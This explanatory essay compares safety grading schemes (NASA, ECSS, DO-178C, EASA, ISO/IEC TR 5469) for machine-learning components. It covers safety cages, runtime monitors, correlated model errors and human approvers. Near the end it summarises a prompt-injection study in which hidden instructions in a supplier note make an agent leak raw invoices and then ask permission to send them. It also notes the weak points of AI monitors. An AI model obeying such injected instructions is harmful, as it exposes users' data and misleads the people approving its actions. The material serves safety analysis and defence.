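Role therefore means something different in each scheme. For NASA it is mainly the type of mission. In the military standard it is authority, but containment is part of the definition, because software is semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if something else can intervene. For ECSS it is the function's worst failure and the safeguard available. Two competent assessors using different schemes can rate the same component differently even if they agree on every fact about it. An outsider can learn little from "Category B" or "index 1" without the name of the scheme and the safeguards that the assessor counted.

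Assessors who share a scheme can disagree too. NASA's classes probably cause the fewest disputes, because anyone can see whether a mission carries people. If two classes seem to fit, the higher one applies, and NASA's Chief Engineer makes the final decision on the definitions. But although the classes are easy to agree on, they leave out something important, because they do not reflect whether the valve has a cut-off.

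ECSS's categories do reflect it, so assessors have to judge whether the cut-off is adequate. Suppose the engine pushes with 400 newtons on a craft of 10,000 kilograms. Two extra seconds of thrust add 8 centimetres per second:

400 × 2 ÷ 10,000 = 0.08 metres per second

At that speed the craft would take more than 40 minutes to drift 200 metres, but only about two minutes to drift 10. An assessor considering the longer distance might accept the timer and assign Category B, while another considering the shorter one might reject it and assign Category A. In its handbook on software dependability, ECSS (2017) treats credit for compensating provisions as a refinement to consider case by case, which leaves room for such disagreement.

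The boundaries between the military categories are also unclear. Their explanatory notes associate autonomous software with parallel processors and many interfaces, and semi-autonomous software with simpler designs. A controller that runs on parallel processors but has an independent cut-off fits the main definition of semi-autonomous software and the note for autonomous software. If the hazard is critical, the choice of category determines whether anyone has to analyse the code.

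The FAA lets applicants choose among several methods, which adds another source of variation. One method, described in FAA's *Computing System Safety* (2020), an earlier edition, counts faults. Software is zero-fault tolerant if a single fault in it could cause harm, and single-fault tolerant if harm also requires a second, independent fault. A cut-off changes a valve controller's grade under this method but may not under the military matrix. Two companies with identical rockets could therefore both follow the guidance and submit different grades for the same valve controller. The FAA requires a framework that lets it validate the applicant's categories, so its reviewers may catch the difference. Applicants can also avoid the problem by giving up tiers and developing all their safety-related software to the standard that the most critical item needs. The FAA accepts this but warns that they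 may find it overly conservative.

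## What happens when these levels are applied to machine learning?

European space engineers can grade an AI component as they would grade ordinary software in the same position. The November 2024 ECSS machine learning handbook reuses the table that sets a program's category from its most critical function and any compensating provision. The handbook covers only Categories B, C and D, so it gives no guidance for a learned component in Category A, where a failure could be catastrophic and no compensating provision exists.

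Assigning a category is easier than meeting its requirements. ECSS acknowledges that developers cannot verify machine learning for critical applications against its standard requirements, which suit deterministic control programs. It advises them to apply the software standards as far as plausible and to drop activities they cannot perform on a learned model. It notes that inspecting the code makes no sense for many complex models. A learned component in Category B may therefore come with less evidence than a conventional program in the same category. ECSS tries to compensate by protecting the rest of the spacecraft from the component.

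### From failure modes to a safety cage

Developers begin with a failure modes and effects analysis, listing the ways each component could fail and tracing how each failure would affect the whole system. They treat the learned model as a black box. Its possible failures include missing, wrong or badly timed output, and faulty input such as too little data, a value outside the specified range, or a 32-bit number where the model requires a 16-bit one.

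Conventional software could fail in all these ways too, so a team can do the analysis before deciding whether to use machine learning. But the causes are different with machine learning. In ECSS's lunar lander example, the model might estimate the distance to the surface incorrectly because its training data contained too few cases like the current one, and nobody would find that fault by reading the program.

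Learned models also make mistakes far more often than engineers would tolerate in conventional flight software. For models that sort inputs into classes, ECSS offers a rule of thumb based on the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of real targets that it detects. ECSS considers a score above 0.9 very good and suggests discarding a model below 0.8, although the acceptable score depends on the application. A model with 0.9 on both parts of the score misses one target in ten. A docking camera takes many images on each approach, so another part of the system has to catch the model's mistakes before they affect the thrusters.

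ECSS recommends that developers consider such protection whenever a failure would be critical or catastrophic. It gives the most space to the safety cage, a runtime monitor that checks the model's output and blocks or replaces it when necessary. Designers pick a condition from which the system can still avoid disaster, then write a rule that acts when the system reaches that condition. For example, if a model controls the pressure in propulsion pipes, the rule keeps the pressure within the pipes' limit.

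Designers have to make a cage tight enough to stop dangerous errors without rejecting good outputs. They also have to check that switching to a backup after an alarm doesn't take the craft through an unsafe state.

### Grading the rendezvous case

In ECSS's rendezvous case, a Kalman filter checks the image-recognition model's distance estimates. The filter repeatedly predicts the current distance from its own last estimate and the craft's known motion, then corrects that prediction with a new measurement, giving more weight to whichever of the two is less uncertain.

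ECSS gives no figures, but a simplified example shows how the check works. Suppose the craft is 50 metres from the target and closing at 10 centimetres per second. One second later, the filter predicts 49.9 metres. If the prediction has a standard error of 0.2 metres and the model's estimate has one of 0.3, the difference between them should have a standard error of:

√(0.2² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.36 metres

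A cage that allows three standard errors either way would accept estimates from about 48.8 to 51 metres. An estimate of 55 metres would trigger the alarm.

ECSS calls a collision catastrophic but does not assign a category to the model or the filter. It describes a lunar lander crash as likely to be critical, but assigns no categories in that example either. The category letters below are therefore inferred from its rules.

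| Learned component | Worst effect | Category without a cage | Category with an adequate cage | Category of a software cage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance estimate for rendezvous | Catastrophic | A (not covered by the handbook) | B | A |
| Distance estimate for lunar landing | Critical | B | C | B |

Moving from Category A to Category B removes no clauses from ECSS's software assurance standard for conventional code, but it determines whether the handbook covers the learned model in the rendezvous case. The filter has to meet Category A instead, which is plausible because it is a fairly short conventional program based on known equations. But it runs within the spacecraft's application software, so any other part of that software that could disturb it would also have to meet Category A.

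The model's Category B also depends on whether the filter is an adequate safeguard, and that depends on where the filter gets its measurements. Suppose it uses only the model's own estimates, and each second these become another 5 centimetres too long. With the uncertainties above, the filter closes about 31% of the gap between its prediction and the estimate each second:

0.2² ÷ (0.2² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.31

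If that percentage stays constant, the gap levels off at about 16 centimetres (0.05 ÷ 0.31), well within the 1.1 metres the cage allows. After a minute, the model overestimates the distance by 3 metres, the filter is wrong by nearly as much, and no alarm has sounded. A filter that relied on a separate laser rangefinder would not follow the drift this way. ECSS's craft has other sensors, but an assessor would need to know whether the filter uses them before accepting Category B.

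ECSS expects that better methods for explaining and formally verifying models will eventually let AI functions work without a cage, even in safety-critical roles. Until then, developers need another way to show that a trained model meets its requirements, and aviation's software standard was not written for such models.

### Where the chain from requirement to code breaks

DO-178C requires developers to trace each requirement to its code and back. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel explain in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) why nobody can do this with a neural network. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, numbers that a training algorithm adjusts until the network performs well on examples. If a requirement is to ignore taxiways that look like runways, no reviewer could point to the weights that make the network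 do so.

Test coverage also stops being informative. In the landing program with "or" typed instead of "and", the tests required at Level A exposed the mistake because they exercised each condition in the code. A typical neural network's code has very few conditions. It multiplies and adds in much the same way for every image, and the differences in behaviour come from the weights. Dmitriev and colleagues cite earlier research in which one randomly chosen input exercised all the code. A team could therefore reach full coverage and learn almost nothing about how the network handles other images.

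Developers might try to treat the weights as configuration data, which DO-178C lets them keep in separate files. They would then have to verify all the behaviour the file produces. That is practical for a short table of settings, but Dmitriev and colleagues consider it impossible for a large network.

They found a way to satisfy DO-178C at Level D. System engineers write the requirements, train the network and freeze it. They give the network to the software team as a finished design, which the team turns into code. In the standard's terms, the written requirements are high-level and the network stands in for the low-level ones. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so nobody has to trace or explain the weights, though the team must still test the software against the written requirements.

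Dmitriev and colleagues concluded in 2022 that a network developed this way could meet every Level D objective without new regulation. This is good evidence that the existing rules can accommodate such a network, but it does little to show that the network is sound, because Level D leaves out the checks that a network would fail. Leaving them out is reasonable when the worst failure condition is minor. The method no longer works at Level C, where the objectives for low-level requirements apply.

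### What EASA asks for instead

For more serious functions, EASA wants developers to show how the model learned, which it calls learning assurance. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) explains that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. Developers must define the system's operating conditions, show that their data represent those conditions, and control how they collect and label the data. They also test the model's performance and robustness, and monitor it in service.

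A team building a camera system to find runways might specify that it will operate at dusk and in snow. The team would then have to show that its training images included snowy runways at dusk. The team would also need test images that had never been used in training.

Testing on unseen examples is valuable, but it takes a very large number of them to support a strong claim. If a network makes no dangerous errors in n independent trials, the highest error rate p consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is roughly:

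(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

To support a claim of no more than one dangerous error in 1,000 landings, a team would need about 3,000 landings without one. A claim of one in 100,000 would take 300,000 landings, and one in a billion would take 3 billion. A thousand images from the same approach are so similar that they would count for little more than one trial. Simulation could supply more landings, but the team would then have to show that the simulated runways resembled real ones closely enough. Developers of conventional software avoid most of this arithmetic by arguing from the quality of their work on requirements and code, but developers of a neural network can make only part of that argument.

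EASA also sorts AI systems by how much they do without a person. At AI Level 1 the system assists people with information or decisions. At Level 2 it makes decisions or takes actions automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. (Level 0 is for automation that is not linked to any decision.)

These AI levels measure authority, so they differ from assurance levels. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article, EASA explains that it classifies AI systems by authority and uses their effect on safety as an additional criterion. A Level 1 system that shows pilots where the runway is could fatally mislead them, while a Level 2 system that adjusts the cabin lights could do little harm.

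Containment also affects how much qualification a tool needs. EASA's paper for regulators suggests that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if people or other systems fully and independently verify its outputs. If an organisation relies on the outputs without this check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The same report-reading tool could therefore need less work if an engineer checks all its outputs.

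### The proposed European rules

EASA's guidance on these points is not yet binding. EASA described its March 2024 concept paper, which covers AI Levels 1 and 2, as a first set of objectives to prepare for later rules. It began proposing those rules in November 2025 with NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment written partly in response to the EU AI Act. The notice contains general specifications for AI in aviation, and a second proposal will connect them to the existing rules for particular areas.

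EASA told Halldale that, at first, the rules would limit the criticality of AI systems and would not allow them to keep learning in operation. Developers could still improve a model, but they would have to train it offline and introduce each new version through a documented change process.

EASA's statement does not specify the highest criticality it would allow, or whether assessors would grade a system before or after counting its safeguards. The order could matter a lot. ECSS excludes learned components only if nothing contains them, so the rendezvous model qualifies once it has an adequate cage, whereas a rule based on severity alone would exclude it however good the cage was.

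The limit on continued learning has a simpler justification. The test results and records concern the version of the model that developers froze, so they apply less and less to a model that keeps changing. ECSS also advises against retraining on board most spacecraft, partly because a system might start to favour actions that give it useful training data over actions that help the mission. ECSS prefers to retrain on the ground. Developers can then run the new version alongside the old one and compare the two while the spacecraft continues to use the old version's output.

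The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that AI systems must meet the same standards as any other system in civil aviation, and that opaque systems are unsuitable where safety is at stake. Taken literally, this would exclude most neural networks from anything above Level D, because they cannot pass the same checks as conventional code. EASA proposes different checks that seem better suited to learned models, but they do not yet have a service record to show whether they give as much protection.

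Public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA had yet to publish its responses. EASA had already released a draft third issue of the concept paper in June (EASA, 2026). The draft covers Level 3 systems, including operations with no person present, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA did not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035.

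Companies will also need an industry standard that sets out how to comply, as DO-178C does for conventional software. EUROCAE and SAE, which develop many avionics standards, formed a joint committee to write one, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Dmitriev and colleagues warned in 2022 that reaching consensus could take many years. EASA's 2024 concept paper still listed the committee's work as in progress.

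### Crossing the role with the technology

In all these schemes, a component's role determines how much assurance it needs, and the technology limits how much its developers can supply. Developers can usually get a conventional program to meet a stricter grade by doing more work, but no known method may be enough for a neural network. ECSS and EASA deal with this by excluding some roles. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC address both the role and the technology in TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety-related systems.

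TR 5469 has six usage levels, which describe how the AI relates to a safety function such as an automatic shutdown:

- A1: the AI is part of the safety system and can make decisions automatically.
- A2: the AI is part of the safety system but cannot make such decisions. It might run diagnostics, for example.
- B1 and B2: engineers use the AI only while developing the safety system. B1 applies if the function they develop with it can make decisions automatically, and B2 if it cannot.
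- C: the AI is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- D: the AI is not part of the safety function and cannot affect it, because designers have separated the two and controlled the AI's behaviour.

The report also sorts the technology into three classes. As Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) summarise them in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, engineers can develop and review the AI with existing techniques fully in class I, partly in class II and not at all in class III. A decision tree short enough to read would plausibly be in class I, and a very large neural network in class III.

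Crossing the usage levels with the classes gives this matrix:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | Existing safety standards can be applied | Developers need an additional set of suitable requirements | No adequate set of methods is known |
| D | Existing safety standards can be applied | Existing safety standards can be applied | Existing safety standards can be applied |

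A model's class makes no difference at level D, because the safety function does not depend on the AI. At every other level, a class III model has no recognised route to acceptance, so a designer who wants to use one has a strong incentive to show that the system belongs at level D.

TR 5469 is only guidance. ISO and IEC are developing a fuller technical specification, TS 22440, which Flehmig and colleagues cite as a committee draft in their 2026 paper. In the meantime, designers have to interpret the usage levels for themselves.

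### A hydrogen monitor at level D

Flehmig and colleagues applied the levels to an AI system that would monitor bunkering, the transfer of fuel from the shore to a ship's tank. The fuel here is compressed hydrogen, which can ignite once it makes up 4% of the air. If sensors detect that concentration, an emergency shutdown system closes the valves and stops the pumps. A shutdown is expensive, and the sensors show only the current concentration. The AI system would forecast how the gas will spread, so operators could slow the transfer or turn on ventilation before a shutdown became necessary.

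Seven small neural networks estimate the size of a leak from the first ten seconds of sensor readings, and the system averages their estimates. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then forecasts the concentration at any point in the room and gives a range around each forecast. The design also includes a check for damaged sensor data and a monitor for conditions unlike those in the training data, though both still need to be built in detail. Operators see whether the forecast is below the 4% limit, approaching it or reaching it, and the system can recommend an action but cannot carry one out.

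Flehmig and colleagues place the system at level D because the emergency shutdown contains no AI and works independently. The valves should close when the sensors detect 4% hydrogen, whatever the forecast.

Flehmig and colleagues trained and tested the system on 32 hydrogen releases, 22 of them physical experiments in a channel 5.8 metres long and 10 of them simulations. On the test releases, when the system had to estimate the leak for itself, its forecasts were wrong by an average of 2.5 percentage points. This error is large compared with a limit of 4%, although the average includes places where the concentration was far above the limit. The system also severely underestimated leaks of more than 1 gram per second, because the training data contained few of them. They acknowledge that it would understate the danger when the leak was at its worst.

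They regard the separate shutdown system as sufficient protection against such errors. This is convincing for the automatic part of the shutdown. The AI receives copies of the shutdown system's sensor readings, so a bad forecast cannot keep the valves open as long as data cannot flow back.

However, operators can also trigger the shutdown by hand. If the pressure in the tank behaves oddly while the forecast stays well below 4%, an operator who might have pressed the button could decide to wait. This matters most if a sensor reads too low, because the automatic shutdown may then fail to trigger, and the forecast, which uses the same reading, will probably be reassuring as well. The operator would then be the last protection, and the AI would have made them less likely to act.

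The forecasts could also change how often the ship depends on the automatic shutdown. For a system that acts only when needed:

accidents per year ≈ demands per year × chance that the shutdown fails on demand

Suppose the shutdown fails once in 1,000 demands. If careful operators allow one leak a year to reach the limit, there will be about one accident every 1,000 years. If they start relying on forecasts that are too low and let three leaks a year reach it, the accident rate triples, even though the shutdown system is the same. Good forecasts would lower the accident rate, which is the purpose of the design. In both cases the AI affects safety indirectly, which sounds more like level C.

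Flehmig and colleagues would respond partly by training operators to treat uncertain forecasts with caution and to take preventive action when in doubt. The system's ranges tend to be cautious. When the Gaussian process was given the true size of the leak, its 95% ranges contained 99% of the actual readings, but they were nearly 13 percentage points wide on average. An operator who acted every time the range included 4% would probably act very often, and might eventually start to ignore the range.

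The system would get an intermediate grade under the US military standard. The software is probably "influential", since nobody has to act on the forecast to avoid an accident, and influential software has an index of 3 when the hazard is catastrophic. Level D is defensible if the safety function is only the automatic shutdown, but level C fits better if it includes the operators' decisions.

Operating experience might eventually supply some of the missing evidence. TR 5469 raises the possibility of adapting the "proven in use" argument from conventional software, which relies on documented conditions of use, a record of failures and an analysis of any differences between past and future use. Flehmig and colleagues suggest that the training data could define the conditions in which operators may trust the system. But serious leaks are rare, so a useful record would take a long time to build.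 Level D also permits a model to keep learning in operation, and a record from before an update would be weaker evidence about the updated model.

The choice between levels C and D could determine whether anyone can use the system. Flehmig and colleagues consider the very low failure rates required of safety functions unachievable for models that learn from data. They do not assign their models to a technology class, which is necessary at level C but not at level D. If an assessor chose class III, TR 5469 would offer no adequate set of methods. Whether the design is accepted may therefore depend on a prediction about how operators will react to a forecast, and the 32 hydrogen releases did not test that prediction.

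## When does isolation contain an AI component's failure?

The hydrogen forecaster could not disturb the emergency shutdown's computers, but it could still lead an operator not to press the shutdown button. Partitioning and containment are separate protections, and an assessor may have good evidence for one and none for the other.

Suppose a delivery drone carries a learned model that estimates its height from camera images and sends the estimate to a conventional flight controller. Engineers can use partitioning to stop the model from taking the controller's memory or processor time. They don't need to study the model to do this, because partitioning restricts any program in the same way. But if the model outputs 40 metres when the drone is at 4, partitioning won't stop the error from reaching the controller, since the controller is supposed to receive the model's estimates.

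Fenn and colleagues show how little partitioning earns by itself. They list what current aviation practice requires before a Level A safeguard can lower an AI component to Level C:

- The component must still reach Level C, and designers can take credit for the safeguard only once in the whole design.
- The safeguard must correctly detect every failure condition of the component, under all operating conditions.
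- No failure of the component may cause the safeguard to fail.

Partitioning helps only with the last of these conditions. Fenn and colleagues consider that one achievable in principle, but are unsure whether the other two can be met for an AI component.

### What each safeguard must detect

If the drone has no safeguard, the model has to meet every safety requirement of the function it performs. Fenn and colleagues think this might be acceptable where those requirements are minimal, but probably not where they are stricter. The table lists the alternatives.

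| Safeguard | On the drone | What it must detect |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Rejects bad height estimates | That a normal-looking estimate is wrong |
| Backup | A radar altimeter replaces the model | That the model has stopped or gone wrong |
| Monitor with backup | The monitor switches to the radar | Wrong estimates, early enough for the switch to help |
| Limit on authority | The controller never descends faster than 2 metres per second | The drone's own speed, and nothing about the model |
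| Safe state | The drone stops descending and hovers | That something is wrong, while hovering is still safe |

A monitor protects against wrong output but sometimes leaves the system with no output, so it suits functions whose loss is tolerable. A range check would accept a wrong height estimate of 40 metres, because that is an ordinary height for a drone. A monitor that checks the estimate against the camera images has to work out the correct height from them, which is close to solving the model's own problem. If the monitor checks only the estimates, somebody has to define which ones are safe without using the images.

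Designers can also give the monitor its own sensor, so that it can detect conditions in which the model performs badly. A monitor with a light meter could stop the drone from relying on its camera at night. This works for weaknesses the designers already know about. Fenn and colleagues point out that it is hard to specify a monitor for inputs that nobody foresaw.

A backup mainly protects against loss of the function. In the basic pattern, the main component has to detect its own failure, suspend itself and alert the backup. Missing output is easy to detect, but wrong answers are harder, and Fenn and colleagues know of little evidence that learned components can diagnose their own wrong answers. They therefore examine designs in which a separate monitor switches to the backup.

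The fullest version of isolation is runtime assurance, in which monitors receive trusted inputs, watch the complex function and hand control to a conventional alternative when safety is at risk. Fenn and colleagues find compelling evidence that this works in aviation, citing an automatic system for avoiding collisions with the ground. That is a favourable case, because a conventional program can compare height, speed and terrain. They also warn about feeding the model and the monitor images cleaned up by the same software, which designers may do because that software often performs some of the monitor's checks. A fault in the software can then give both of them bad input at once, and the software has to meet the same strict requirements as the monitor.

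Some newer designs adjust the output instead of switching it off. One replaces an uncertain estimate with a worst-case value, which on the drone would mean assuming that the ground is close. This design gives no protection when the model is confidently wrong. Another enlarges the box that an object detector draws around each obstacle so that it is sure to cover the whole obstacle. The proof of this coverage applies only to obstacles that the detector has found.

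Limits on authority avoid much of this difficulty. With its descent capped at 2 metres per second, the drone would hit the ground about as hard as if dropped from 20 centimetres, however wrong the model's height estimate was. The limit can also tighten as the danger grows. For a lunar landing, ECSS suggests a referee that gives a conventional distance estimate more weight than the learned one as the craft nears the surface.

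Low authority can also lower a component's grade. The notional hazard analysis in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* rates a learned runway detector's failure to find the runway as only major and allows it once in 10,000 approaches. The detector does not operate the controls, and conventional subsystems limit and monitor its output.

A safe state makes detection easier because the safeguard can flag an error without working out the right answer. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the flaps and slats on the wings, and the system disconnected if they disagreed by too much for too long. The crew could then continue and land using backup procedures. In a Swedish railway system, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

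Many systems have no such state, or have one only briefly. The drone can hover only until its battery runs down, and it might tip over if it brakes hard out of a fast descent.

### What a shared mistake does to the numbers

Three quantities determine how much protection a monitor gives. The component makes unsafe errors at a rate p. A fraction c of those errors defeats the component and its monitor together, and the monitor misses any other unsafe error with probability m. The rate of unsafe errors that get through is then:

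p[c + (1 − c)m]

Suppose the drone's model makes one unsafe error in 1,000 hours (p = 0.001) and the monitor misses one independent error in 10,000 (m = 0.0001).

| Errors that defeat both (c) | Unsafe errors that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 million hours |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 900,000 hours |
| 1% | about 1 in 100,000 hours |
| 10% | about 1 in 10,000 hours |

If only 1% of errors defeat both the AI component and its monitor (c = 1%), the drone is about 100 times more dangerous than multiplying p by m suggests. Improving the monitor would hardly help, because even catching all the remaining errors would reduce the danger by only about 1%. The designers would do better to look for whatever the component and monitor share, such as a camera, a map or an assumption about what the ground looks like.

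Measuring c is harder than measuring p. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than one unsafe error in 10,000, from any cause, the team would have to watch it catch about 30,000 in a row. At one error per 1,000 hours, that takes 30 million hours of flight, or more than three years for a thousand drones flying day and night. Inserting errors is faster, but the team would insert only the kinds of error it had thought of. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, found the same problem with conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They found that experiments cannot establish that separately written programs fail independently at the very low rates that life-critical systems need, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to let engineers assume it.

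*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that a learned model always gives the same answer to the same input once it has stopped learning. Running it again on the same input therefore does not help, and its failure probability is the share of inputs it gets wrong, weighted by how often they occur. In Pai's example, an aircraft braking system looks for no-entry signs at airports in sequences of 12 images. If the model missed a sign in 10% of images, and the misses were independent, it would miss all 12 about once in a trillion sequences. But 12 images of one dirty sign in low sun are nearly identical, so the true figure could be closer to the share of signs that are dirty and badly lit.

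### Programs that fail together

The best-known test of independence is an experiment from the 1980s. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students did not discuss the program with one another, and each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

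Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while independent failures at their individual rates would have produced about 126 such tests. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, since earlier use had already removed its ambiguities. Some of the mistakes were natural. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line.

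Their results for individual pairs show how widely c can vary. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from California failed on all of them. Another Virginia program failed on 53 inputs, none of which made the Californian program fail. The Californian program could therefore have been an excellent monitor for the second Virginia program but useless for the first, although a comparison would still raise the alarm if both programs were wrong in different ways. A designer could not have known from the students' locations which pair to choose.

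The experiment was controversial. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused some supporters of multi-version programming of misdescribing their work. They concluded only that using several versions may deliver less reliability than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it never works, and they acknowledged that the result might not extend to other programs.

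In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs written by several tools.

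Ron and colleagues nevertheless consider their results strong evidence for using several versions. When they grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per trio. Much of this gain came from outvoting a single bad program, which failed 10,469 times. That was more than the other 47 programs combined, which averaged about 173 failures each. Voting is very good at removing mistakes that only one program makes, but it could not remove the failures on about 419 inputs that many programs got wrong together. Nearly a third of the trios still failed at least once.

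### Can one learned model guard another?

ECSS advises designers of safety cages, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML". A second learned model brings its own uncertainties and may share a weakness with the first. For Category B applications, ECSS also suggests that the model and its cage share as little hardware as possible, including power supplies, memory and data connections.

Research on language models supports the advice. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models' answers and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. More accurate pairs did so more often, so choosing two better models would tend to lower p but raise c. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection between them, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong.

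In a test on Colombian law, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but majority voting provides no way to identify which one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. The models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

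These tests covered knowledge and prediction, but two models might fail more independently if one performed a task and the other checked it for something specific. The ECSS advice is also hard to follow when no conventional program can do the checking. Fenn and colleagues note that many monitors that recognise unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned.

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) offers a sensible compromise for a neural network that controls which way a spacecraft points. An AI watchdog examines the network's internal activity for signs that its performance is about to degrade, while separate guardrails enforce hard limits on the spacecraft's behaviour. The watchdog may warn early of trouble that no simple rule would recognise, and if it fails, the guardrails still enforce those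 limits. An assessor following ECSS would base any reduction in the network's grade on the guardrails alone.

The problem grows when one general-purpose model supplies many components. Suppose an airline uses the same model to read engine reports, draft maintenance plans, check the plans and summarise them for the engineer who signs them off. The checker and the summariser seem to guard against mistakes in the other two components. If they each missed 1% of dangerous mistakes, independently of each other, only one mistake in 10,000 would get past both. But if the model misreads an abbreviation for a cracked part, it will probably misread it in all four components, and the two safeguards could then provide almost no protection.

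Separate prompts and servers would not fix this, because they provide partitioning and the shared mistake is in the weights. A checker from another company would help somewhat, though research on correlated errors suggests not by much. A conventional rule would help more, such as a program that refuses any plan that leaves out a part number in the engine report.

The airline would also have to consider functions that do not guard one another. If the same model schedules crews and orders spare parts, an outage or a bad update could disrupt maintenance, crews and supplies at the same time. Assessors who had rated each loss as minor on its own would need to rate them together. Under the avionics rule for common items, the model would take the level required by the worst failure condition that any of its uses could lead to.

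### A person as the safeguard

Designers who cannot build an adequate monitor often require a person to approve the AI's output. ECSS lists human veto rights among the building blocks of a safety cage. In the formula, the person is a monitor, and experiments can estimate how often people miss a wrong answer. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output.

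*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%, so even they failed to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions.

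The figures may not carry over to clinics, because the suggestions were simulated and a product that was wrong 30% of the time would be unlikely to stay in use. It is not obvious that clinics would do better, though, since radiologists who saw a wrong suggestion once a month might be even less ready for it.

Training does not seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. Doctors trained in AI worked through six cases and could consult a language model's advice. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. According to AI-Rx, a medical newsletter, those doctors averaged 73.3% diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for doctors given advice without errors. If the planted errors account for the whole gap, accuracy on the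 three affected cases was about 23 percentage points lower. Some of that difference may reflect how much good advice helped the other doctors, since no group worked without AI.

How often people catch an AI's mistakes depends on who they are and how much work a correction takes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy, in a task where people identified something and then saw advice. Members of the public switched to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases and cadets in 3.9%, but the cadets' background did not seem to make them correspondingly more willing to accept correct advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

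The approver faces another difficulty with AI agents, which act through tools such as email and file storage. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, and the agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, but the request is unsafe because of what happened several steps earlier.

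Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about such requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
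| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information clearly helped reviewers, but the advantage of the last display over the full log is less certain because the margin of error includes no difference. Even with the best display, reviewers let through about a quarter of the unsafe requests, so their approval reduced the danger by a factor of about four, compared with 10,000 for the monitor in the drone example. These volunteers also knew that judging requests was their whole task. Someone who approves 50 harmless requests a day might read the next one less carefully.

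It would be natural to combine the reviewer with an automatic monitor. The one that Hossain and colleagues built, which tracks where the contents of each file came from, detected 89.2% of 120 violations and missed 10.8%. Multiplying 10.8% by the reviewers' 24.2% suggests that only 2.6% of violations would get past both. But the reviewer's display gets its evidence from the monitor, so a violation that the monitor misses never appears on the screen. If reviewers approve all of those, and 24.2% of the rest, the share that gets through is:

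0.108 + 0.892 × 0.242 ≈ 0.32

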